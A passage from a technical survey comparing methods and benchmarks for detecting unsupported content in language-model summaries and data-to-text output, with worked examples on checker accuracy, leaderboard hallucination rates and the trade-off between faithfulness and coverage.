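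On the same six datasets as SummaC, with slightly different labels for one of them, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment method. *Trust but Verify*, a 2025 survey of these methods by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, calls question answering the most effective approach. But *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small trained verifier, compares checkers on a wider range of texts, including answers to questions as well as summaries. On its ten datasets, QAFactEval scored 66.5%, below both the simpler version of SummaC (67.9%) and the new verifier (74.7%). Question answering is also slow. In Laban and colleagues' tests, two earlier metrics of this type processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC processed over 430.

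### Splitting a text into claims

Claim verification splits the text into claims, finds relevant passages in the source, labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and combines the labels. The Houston summary has two claims, one of them supported, so its precision is 0.5. A stricter rule would reject the whole summary because of the unsupported claim.

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of claims and documents. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 claims each, so comparing every claim with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography.

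A claim can change meaning out of context. Suppose the summary had read "Houston beat Denver. It will host San Antonio on Sunday." A checker given only the second sentence may interpret "it" as Denver and accept the claim. Many systems therefore rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, much as the AIS framework requires for human annotators. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes this rewriting as complementary to splitting, because it adds information to the pieces that splitting produces.

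The order of the operations matters too. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a language model first decide whether a sentence contains anything to verify, then rewrite it with the missing context so that it stands alone, identify how its parts are related, and only then split it. The model can also stop and report that the sentence cannot stand alone, which is safer than guessing what a pronoun means.

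Splitting a sentence into shorter claims can remove qualifiers as well as the context that pronouns need. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The shorter claim that France has 64.5 million people could be wrong, because it no longer excludes the overseas departments. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this problem, but a wrong year would then make the entire claim count as unsupported.

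TriQua stores the population as the core of the claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A language model checks them together and marks any part that is wrong, so the sentence scores 2/3 if only the year is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for a method that keeps claims whole. The gain is small, and partial credit can be misleading. In the Houston summary, "on Sunday" could count as a correct detail of a game that Houston is not hosting.

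Splitting a sentence into claims does little to improve accuracy when a verifier can handle the whole sentence. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, changed other checkers' scores by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with ten newer or retrained checkers, and no average score changed by more than half a point. Rewriting claims to stand alone did not help in either study, perhaps because models usually guess correctly what a pronoun refers to when they have the right document. The main reasons to split are to show a reader which part of a sentence is wrong and to search for evidence in a long source.

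### Verifiers trained on synthetic errors

A small model can learn to do the labeling, but it needs many examples of supported and unsupported claims. Human annotation is expensive, so researchers generate the examples with language models. *MiniCheck* used two methods to generate them with GPT-4.

One method of creating training data starts with a claim and generates documents to check it against. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined. For "Houston beat Denver", these might be "The game between Houston and Denver ended 108–96" and "Houston had the higher score." GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences, which supports the claim, and another that leaves one out. Without the sentence about the higher score, a reader cannot tell who won. The researchers keep the second document only if GPT-4 confirms that the remaining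 information does not support the fact. Because the two documents are nearly identical but only one supports the claim, a model trained on them has to learn to check for every piece of evidence.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarizes each third of it in one sentence, and GPT-3.5 splits the summaries into facts. A program removes one sentence of the document at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts the remaining text still supports. GPT-4 also compares each summary with the other two thirds, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

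These methods produced about 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and trained a model with 770 million parameters. The model's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to the 75.3% of GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Much stronger judges have appeared since, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

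Researchers can also put errors into a correct text instead of removing evidence from the source. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert 11 types of error, such as contradictions and baseless additions, into correct outputs for tasks including summarization and data-to-text. Their detector returns the type of error, the words affected and a corrected text. On a test set built the same way, it distinguished faulty from correct outputs 89% of the time, and the words it marked matched the inserted errors with an F1 score of 0.76.

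Synthetic labels are not always reliable. GPT-4o rejected about 18% of its own inserted errors when it checked them against written criteria. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 66% of the examples met all their requirements without editing. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make on their own, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than a high score on real outputs.

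FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters, generates an explanation along with each verdict. Si and colleagues began with 52,000 existing training examples and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write an explanation and a label for each. They discarded an example if the label was wrong, if the explanation did not make the model they were training more likely to give the correct label, or if the example did little to help the model label other kinds of examples. This left about 28,000 examples.

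After training on these, FaithLens was trained with reinforcement learning. It received one reward for the correct label and another if its explanation helped an untrained model of the same size reach that label. The second reward favors explanations that a weaker model can follow, but an explanation that simply states the label might also earn it, so the reward does not guarantee sound reasoning.

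### Language models as judges

A general language model can also do this check without special training. Its prompt contains the source and the text to check, defines what counts as support, and specifies the answer format. In *HalluScan* (2026), the model splits a response into claims and labels each as supported or not, and the score is the share labeled as supported. The prompt gives explicit criteria for each rating. *HalluScan* also randomizes the order of the claims, because a claim's position can affect its label.

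A good prompt for the Houston summary would have the judge quote the most relevant sentence from the document before each verdict. For the claim about Sunday, the judge should quote "Denver will host San Antonio on Sunday", which makes the mismatch easy to see. The output could be a score of 0.5, which is enough to compare systems, or the word "Houston" marked as wrong in the second sentence, which is what an editor needs.

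A prompt for judging faithfulness should tell the judge to use only the source, although models do not always follow that instruction. *HalluScan*'s judge compares claims with the provided context "and general knowledge", so it might accept the correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race.

Asking a model judge for evidence mainly helps the person who reads its verdict. Si and colleagues found that having models write an explanation before answering made little or no difference to their accuracy. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next, and Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that a judge may favor its own outputs.

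Si and colleagues compared judges with trained verifiers on 12 datasets. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The costs are for 1,200 checks:

| Checker | Average macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
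| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 | – |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | – |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. Their averages differ by 0.3, which means little when the labels are uncertain. An earlier audit of these benchmarks found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, so Si and colleagues used a cleaned version. FaithLens was 7 points better on meeting summaries, and GPT-5.2 was 3 points better on one set of news summaries. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, and a newer judge might score higher.

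The difference in cost is much clearer, although the estimate for FaithLens assumes $0.80 per hour for a graphics card, and a developer who leaves the card idle for much of the day would pay more per check. The model underlying FaithLens scored only 56.3 before its special training, so the training allowed a small model to match a far more expensive one on this task.

### Checks that need no trained verifier

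Some methods use an ordinary language model without training it or prompting it to judge the text. One approach generates several texts from the same source and treats disagreement among them as a sign that some content may be unsupported. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that this takes several times as much computation as generating one text. The approach also fails when a model makes the same unsupported addition every time, as it might if it had learned to call every football player American.

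The detector that Bouke tested, which compares a sentence's probability with and without the source, can miss an error in a sentence that borrows most of its words from the source. For the claim about Houston's next game, the important probabilities might be:

| Word | With the report | Without it | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| San Antonio | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
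| Sunday | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 |

The average is 1.50, so the sentence appears to depend heavily on the report and would probably pass. Only "Houston", the wrong word, becomes less likely when the model is given the source. Bouke suggests that a future version could treat such negative values as a sign of contradiction.

Averaging scores over a whole answer hides even more detail. On RAGTruth, using the largest scoring model's average for an answer to detect whether it contained an unsupported sentence gave a detection score of 0.736, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the score of the answer's lowest-scoring sentence instead raised this to 0.814.

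The method can also help identify which passage supports a sentence. It divides the source into five chunks, removes them one at a time, and returns the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators examined 120 supported sentences and found that the returned chunk fully or partly supported 82.5% of them. But if two chunks contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect.

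Bouke compared this signal with trained verifiers and a judge on the same sentences. The combined version in the table adds the effects of removing chunks, perplexity and sentence length, and needs some labeled examples. Compute is in billions of operations per sentence on RAGTruth:

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | RAGBench (short answers) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the source, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.717 | – | – | 429 |
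| Dependence on the source, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
| Combined version, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 17,897 |
| Entailment, source in chunks | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 | – |
| MiniCheck, whole source | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 717 |
| Judge, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 20,376 |

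The version that uses the least compute needs about one forty-seventh as much as the judge. MiniCheck is the more relevant comparison, however, because it needs less than twice as much compute as that version and is far more accurate on RAGTruth. Measuring dependence on the source therefore makes most sense where no trained verifier suits the language or subject. On RAGBench, however, the trained verifiers were not significantly better than the combined version.

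MiniCheck scored 0.831 when it was given the whole source and 0.792 when it was given one chunk at a time. Splitting the document helped SummaC's entailment model, which was trained only on ordinary sentence pairs, but it hurts a verifier that has learned to combine evidence from several sentences. Developers should therefore match passage size to the checker's training.

Adding the dependence signal raised the chunk-by-chunk entailment model's score on RAGTruth from 0.721 to 0.793. It did not improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that reads the whole source.

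Using a cheap verifier before an expensive judge may be more useful. If 3% of 1,200 claims are unsupported, a verifier that catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the supported ones would raise about 149 flags, of which only 32 would be right. At the prices above, sending the flagged claims to GPT-5.2 would cost about $1.90, compared with $15.30 for all 1,200, and the judge could remove many of the false alarms. The four unsupported claims that the verifier missed would not reach the judge, so a developer who needs to catch nearly every error should set the verifier to flag more claims.

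## How often current models add unsupported content

A hallucination rate of 7% on a leaderboard usually means that an automatic checker flagged 7% of the model's texts. Checkers miss some unsupported texts and flag some supported ones, so the true rate can be well above or below the published one.

### What a reported rate means

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's texts contains unsupported content. The checker's sensitivity, Se, is the share of those texts that it flags (its recall). Its specificity, Sp, is the share of fully supported texts that it accepts. The reported rate is then

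observed rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the real errors that the checker catches, and the second is its false alarms. Take 1,000 texts with a true rate of 3%, and a checker with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The checker flags 21 of the 30 unsupported texts and about 49 of the 970 supported ones. The reported rate is 7%, more than twice the true one, and only 30% of the flags are correct. With the same checker, other true rates give these results:

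| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 12% |
| 3% | 7.0% | 30% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 61% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 86% |

The measured rate is too high when unsupported content is rare, because almost every text is supported and each one could be wrongly flagged. When unsupported content is common, missed errors outnumber these false alarms, so the measured rate is too low.

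Anyone who knows Se and Sp can work backward to the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A checker also multiplies the gap between two models' true rates by the denominator, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, since balanced accuracy is the average of Se and Sp. Here the denominator is 0.65, so models with true rates of 3% and 6% get reported rates of 7.0% and 8.9%. The second model makes twice as many errors but looks only slightly worse. This assumes that the checker works equally well on both models' texts. If it is worse at spotting one model's errors, the reported rates can rank the two models in the wrong order.

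The correction only works if Se and Sp come from texts like the ones being checked. A developer can estimate the true rate more directly by having people read all the flagged texts and a sample of the rest. In the example, the readers would check 70 flagged texts and find 21 real errors. If they also read 200 of the 930 unflagged texts and found two errors, that would suggest about nine missed errors among all 930, and a true rate of 3%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in 200 texts is compatible with anywhere from two to about 30 missed errors among the 930.

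### How well checkers agree with people

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, deliberately collected summaries that are hard to check. They started from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination detection, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarize short articles. Five checkers judged the summaries by ten models, and the researchers looked for articles where the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing noisy passages, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages. (A later version has 750 summaries of 75.)

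Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labeled the summaries. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterward, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from clearly faulty ones, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option.

No checker had a balanced accuracy above 58% on this set, where guessing would score 50%. Much of this is because Bao and colleagues chose summaries that the checkers disagreed on. If two checkers disagree on every summary in a set, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies must add up to 100%, however good both are on ordinary text. With five checkers, this kind of selection still lowers accuracy, but by less. The summaries also seem hard in themselves, since three versions of MiniCheck, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only 50%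 to 55%.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested checkers on easier sets too. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has returned.) They left out FaithBench's ambiguous summaries. The two language-model judges used a prompt from FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark for answers based on long documents. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for judging whole summaries:

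| Checker | AggreFact (older systems) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

On RAGTruth, GPT-4o's score gives a shrinking factor of 0.65, the same as in the worked example. HHEM-2.1-Open's factor is 0.29, so a true gap of three percentage points between two models would appear as less than one point.

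*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with crowdworkers as annotators of data-to-text output. The texts were 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that four models wrote from fresh data. Of the 230 crowdworkers who took a qualification test, 50 passed and 45 took part. The crowdworkers and the models marked spans that contradicted the data, could not be checked against it or were misleading. They also marked other problems, such as incoherent or repetitive wording, so not every mark concerns faithfulness.

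The F1 score in the table compares each model's marks with the crowdworkers'. It gives partial credit for overlapping spans and requires the same category:

| Annotator | Outputs with at least one mark | Marks per output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 71% | 2.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters) | 56% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 64% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71% | 2.1 | 0.28 |
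| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 1.9 | 0.21 |

Individual annotators found a problem in anywhere from 56% to 95% of the same texts. Gemini and the crowdworkers both put the rate at 71%, but they often marked different words, so a checker can get the overall rate right while disagreeing with people about where the errors are.

The low F1 scores are partly due to crowdworkers' errors. On outputs marked by two crowdworkers, the best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers reviewed 108 marks by crowdworkers and judged 49 correct and 31 wrong. Of 108 marks by models, they judged 52 correct and 26 wrong. (The rest were partly correct, in the wrong category or undecidable.) Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 outputs, compared with $3.60 for o3-mini, and added little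 accuracy here, though experts might have done better.

A much simpler method, word overlap, sometimes works as well. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short hotel descriptions that language models wrote from data about each property. Word overlap correlated with human judgments at 0.63, often better than more complex methods. This may be because a faithful hotel description tends to reuse words from its source, such as "rooftop pool". The same method would fail on a basketball report that gives the right numbers to the wrong team.

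### Using human annotations to judge new summaries

Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge, by showing a language model the mistakes that people had found in other summaries of the same article. For example, an annotator's note that one summary wrongly credited Camilo Villegas with the golf record should help the model detect the same mistake in a new summary.

In a test of the method, FaithJudge labeled each FaithBench summary when given the annotations for the other nine summaries of the same article. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 clearly faulty summaries and 27 of the 203 clean ones, for a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. It flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst problem was "benign", meaning an unsupported addition that is true or acceptable to readers. More examples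 mainly raised its sensitivity. People must first annotate several summaries of every article, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than a stream of new documents.

FaithJudge also changed the order of the models. Its order differed from the human annotators' on six of the 45 possible pairs of ten models, while the order on Vectara's leaderboard, which used the small checker HHEM, differed on 16. A random order would differ on about 22.

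This comparison may understate how well the leaderboard ranks models. The annotators' rates in FaithBench's first version put only six pairs of models in a different order from the leaderboard at that time, with two more pairs tied. The later comparison used more articles and a different rule for merging labels. Ten models are also too few to settle which ranking method is better.

There is a stronger case that the leaderboard's rates were too low. In August 2025, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, the leaderboard listed rates of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for o3-mini, or about seven and eight faulty summaries in roughly 1,000 articles. FaithBench took its articles from the same set, and on 72 of them FaithJudge flagged 21 summaries by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25 by o3-mini. At the false-alarm rate measured on FaithBench, at most ten of the flags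 for each model would be mistakes, leaving more faulty summaries than the leaderboard found in the whole set. The models may have written new summaries for the second test, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and one of its models was near the top of the August ranking, at 0.9%. Its employees nevertheless co-wrote the paper that documents HHEM's weaknesses.

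### Rates for summaries and grounded answers

Four sets of results cover recent models, and they measure different things:

| | Vectara, original | Vectara, new | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | About 1,000 articles, median 217 words | 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens | FaithBench articles and RAGTruth sources | Documents of up to 32,000 tokens |
| Task | Summarize | Summarize in at most 20% of the length | Summarize, answer questions, describe data | Summarize, answer questions, rephrase |
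| Checker | HHEM-2.1 | Commercial version of HHEM | o3-mini with human annotations | Several language models |
| Refusals | Not counted as errors | Not counted as errors | Invalid responses count as errors | Count as failures |
| Lowest rate | 0.6% (Finix-S1-32B) | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 6.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 25.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Vectara replaced its original articles in late 2025 because the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and roughly half are complex texts such as a technical manual for a processor. Vectara instructs models to use only the passage and not to infer anything. Rates of unsupported content were higher for longer and more complex articles, and much higher overall than on the old set. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5,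 Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The articles are private, which prevents developers from tuning their models to them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate can make a model look more accurate. Suppose a model would make errors on 10% of all articles, but it declines the hardest 5%, where it would have been wrong half the time. It then makes errors on 7.5% of all articles, and its reported rate is 7.9% because only the articles it summarizes are counted. Vectara reports the share of articles each model summarizes and limits its top-25 list to models that summarize at least 95%. On the original articles, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but summarized only 89.5% of them.

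FACTS Grounding treats refusals more strictly. Judges first decide whether a response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. A refusal would fail the first step. The benchmark has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the longest documents are about 20,000 words and that the tasks require no creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics.

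The share of responses that failed version 2 of FACTS Grounding, from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, is below beside the rates that Vectara gave for the same models:

| Model | Failed FACTS Grounding | Vectara, new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% |
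| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 38.2% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | – |
| o3 | 63.8% | – |

The margin of error is about two points for most models and three for Claude Opus 4.5, so GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are effectively tied. Faithful responses that don't answer the request also count as failures, so the table can't show whether o3 invented more than GPT-5 or answered fewer requests properly.

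Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable either. In December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6%, a higher score than any 2025 model got in version 2. Google changed the judges between versions, which is a more likely explanation for the lower scores than a decline in the best models.

All these models date from 2025, and laboratories have since released stronger ones, which may not be more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on FACTS Grounding than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5.

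FaithJudge covers somewhat older models but separates the tasks. Tamber and colleagues added question answering and data-to-text from RAGTruth, dropping any source for which no earlier model had made an error. The remaining sources are probably harder than average. The table gives the share of flagged or invalid responses:

| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth data-to-text |
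|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 37.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 34.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

Every model did best on question answering, where the two Gemini models each had only one flagged response out of 139. Answers may be shorter than summaries and leave less room for additions, though the passages may also have been easier. A later version of this leaderboard, also copied on Ecosyste.ms, puts Gemini 2.5 Flash first with an overall rate of 6.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7%, a difference of two responses out of 511, so their order could easily be due to chance.

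### Rates for text generated from data

*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) found that small open models wrote fluent descriptions of data, but 76% to 86% of the outputs, depending on the model, contained at least one error. The paper introduced QUINTD, a tool that downloads new data from public sources so that models cannot have seen it in training.

The 71% that crowdworkers marked in the later study is not comparable with the earlier figure, so it is not evidence of a small improvement. The later study collected its data with QUINTD and included two small models and two larger ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. But the crowdworkers also marked problems of style, and almost 30% of the marks that the researchers reviewed were wrong. The researchers used the texts to test annotators and welcomed some errors in them.

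The data-to-text column of the FaithJudge table is better evidence of progress. In that task, a model writes an overview of a business from a structured record of details such as its opening hours. The rate was 51.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 20.0% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RAGTruth's summaries, the same three models were within four points of each other. The gap between weak and strong models therefore seems to be much larger when they describe structured data than when they summarize. Llama 3.1 8B made far more errors with data than with articles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer.

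Gemini's 4.0% comes from six flagged outputs out of 150, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 9%, before allowing for the judge's mistakes. To correct for those mistakes, subtract FaithJudge's false-alarm rate from the 4.0% and divide by 0.70, a figure derived from its balanced accuracy of 85.1% on RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs. The true rate would be 5.7% if FaithJudge raised no false alarms and 2.8% if it wrongly flagged 2% of good texts. If it wrongly flagged 4%, all six flags could be mistakes. The correction is only a guide, because the 85.1% comes from texts by older models, whose errors may be easier to spot.

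Eida and colleagues' experiment with statements about small tables points to a similar level. Human evaluators judged 3.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's statements false, compared with 44% of Llama 3.1 8B's. If errors were independent, a description with five such statements, one per sentence, would contain at least one error 16% of the time for the larger model and 94% of the time for the smaller one. So although strong models get most individual statements right, they still make errors often enough to matter in longer reports.

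These tests use short records and small tables, so they don't show how often a strong model would err in a 300-word basketball report, which needs totals, comparisons and some history.

### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall FACTS score but was not in Vectara's top 25. Much of this difference arises because the overall score averages FACTS Grounding with tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead on memory and search but came fourth on Grounding.

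Rankings also depend on what counts as an error. In the first version of FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth out of ten, with an error rate of 49%, when only clearly unwanted content counted. When questionable and benign additions counted too, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to seventh, because it often added information that was true or sensible but absent from the article. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in VeriGray, where more of its sentences were debatable than clearly unfaithful. How a user would rank such models depends on whether they want helpful background or need a strict record.

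Model rankings can change again when a benchmark also requires complete answers. On the image questions in the FACTS suite, GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% to 59.9%) and had a higher combined score (46.9% to 44.1%).

When one unsupported claim is enough to count a whole text as unfaithful, longer texts fail more often. If 0.5% of a model's claims are unsupported, about 2.5% of its summaries will contain an error if each makes five claims, and about 9.5% if each makes 20. Differences in length could therefore explain part of the gap between the 3.3% and 13.6% rates on Vectara's new articles. Yuan and Zhang's results suggest that heavy reasoning may also contribute, since GPT-5's faithfulness scores fell as it reasoned more. Vectara's comparison cannot separate the effects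 of length and reasoning.

The choice of judge changes the rates more than the order. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from each of the three:

| Responses by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

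The rate of unsupported content in o3-mini's responses is more than three times as high under the strictest judge as under the most lenient. All three judges still rank Llama 4 Maverick last. None ranks its own responses first, but with only three models, this is limited evidence that the judges don't favor their own responses. The top two models swap places under one judge, by only two responses out of 511.

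## The trade-off between faithfulness, coverage and fluency

A system can lower its rate of unsupported content by writing less, copying more of the source's wording, or leaving out background that readers would find useful. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the system left out or copied.

People often say that faithful text is less fluent, and how much the two qualities conflict depends greatly on what "fluent" means. It can mean that the sentences are grammatical and natural, that they resemble what people wrote for the same source, or that the writer was free to rephrase and draw inferences.

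### What it costs to leave out doubtful claims

Coverage has the most direct conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a complete text should convey ten facts, and a system has a claim ready for each. Five claims have a 0.99 chance of being supported, three have a 0.90 chance and two have a 0.60 chance, all independently. If the system writes all ten, the chance of a text without errors is

0.99⁵ × 0.90³ × 0.60² ≈ 0.25

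Leaving out the most doubtful claims raises this chance but lowers coverage, which is the expected number of supported claims divided by ten:

| Claims written | Chance of no errors | Share of written claims that are supported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 25% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The first eight | 69% | 95.6% | 76.5% |
| The first five | 95% | 99.0% | 49.5% |

Dropping more claims to improve faithfulness loses more correct ones for each error removed. Dropping the two weakest claims removes 0.8 errors and 1.2 correct claims on average, or 1.5 correct claims per error. Dropping the next three removes 0.3 errors and 2.7 correct claims, or nine correct claims per error.

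Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a supported claim is worth *b* to the reader and an unsupported one does harm *c*, the system should write a claim with probability *p* of being supported only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If an error does four times as much harm as a correct claim does good, the threshold is 0.80 and the system should write eight claims. At 20 times, the threshold is about 0.95 and it should write five. The value *b* can also differ between claims, so leaving one out is not always the cautious choice. A medical note that omits a penicillin allergy, for example, may be more dangerous than one that adds a minor unsupported detail.

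Real systems have to estimate these probabilities. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter that scores each claim in an answer by its similarity to the retrieved documents and removes claims that score below a threshold. For each of 30 answers with labeled claims, they found the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim was supported. They then chose a threshold strict enough to make a target share of new answers fully supported.

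The filter met or nearly met its targets, but at a high cost. Across six combinations of model and question set, 56% to 76% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. With a target of 95%, the share rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. Between 49% and 90% of the answers were left with no claims at all, and these empty answers counted as fully supported. The results for GPT-4o-mini show how much that matters:

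| Target | Search questions: answers with any claims left | Of those, fully supported | Trivia questions: answers with any claims left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

Stricter filtering made the remaining answers to trivia questions more reliable, but it left most answers to search questions empty. One likely reason is that the filter measures a claim's similarity to the source, which is a poor guide to whether the source supports it. For example, "Houston will host San Antonio" is very similar to a report that Denver will host San Antonio, but the report doesn't support it. The calibration set also had only 30 answers. At that size, the standard formula sets the 95% threshold at the strictest level that any of them required, so one unsupported claim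 with a high score can empty most of the test answers. The experiment used only 60 questions per set and two older, small models, which also labeled the claims in their own answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting, alongside any such result, the share of answers that still contain a claim after filtering and the share of those answers that are fully correct. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. They apply this check only to answers that passed it before filtering, which separates information the filter removed from information the original model left out. A developer of basketball reports could do something similar by listing the facts that every report must include, such as the winner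 and the final score.

These trade-offs apply within a single system, but a better system can improve both faithfulness and coverage. In Yuan and Zhang's human evaluation, GPT-5 scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-4.1 with extracted key sentences, and its lead was much larger on completeness (4.48 to 2.77). However, it was less concise (3.17 to 4.42).

### Whether natural sentences are less faithful

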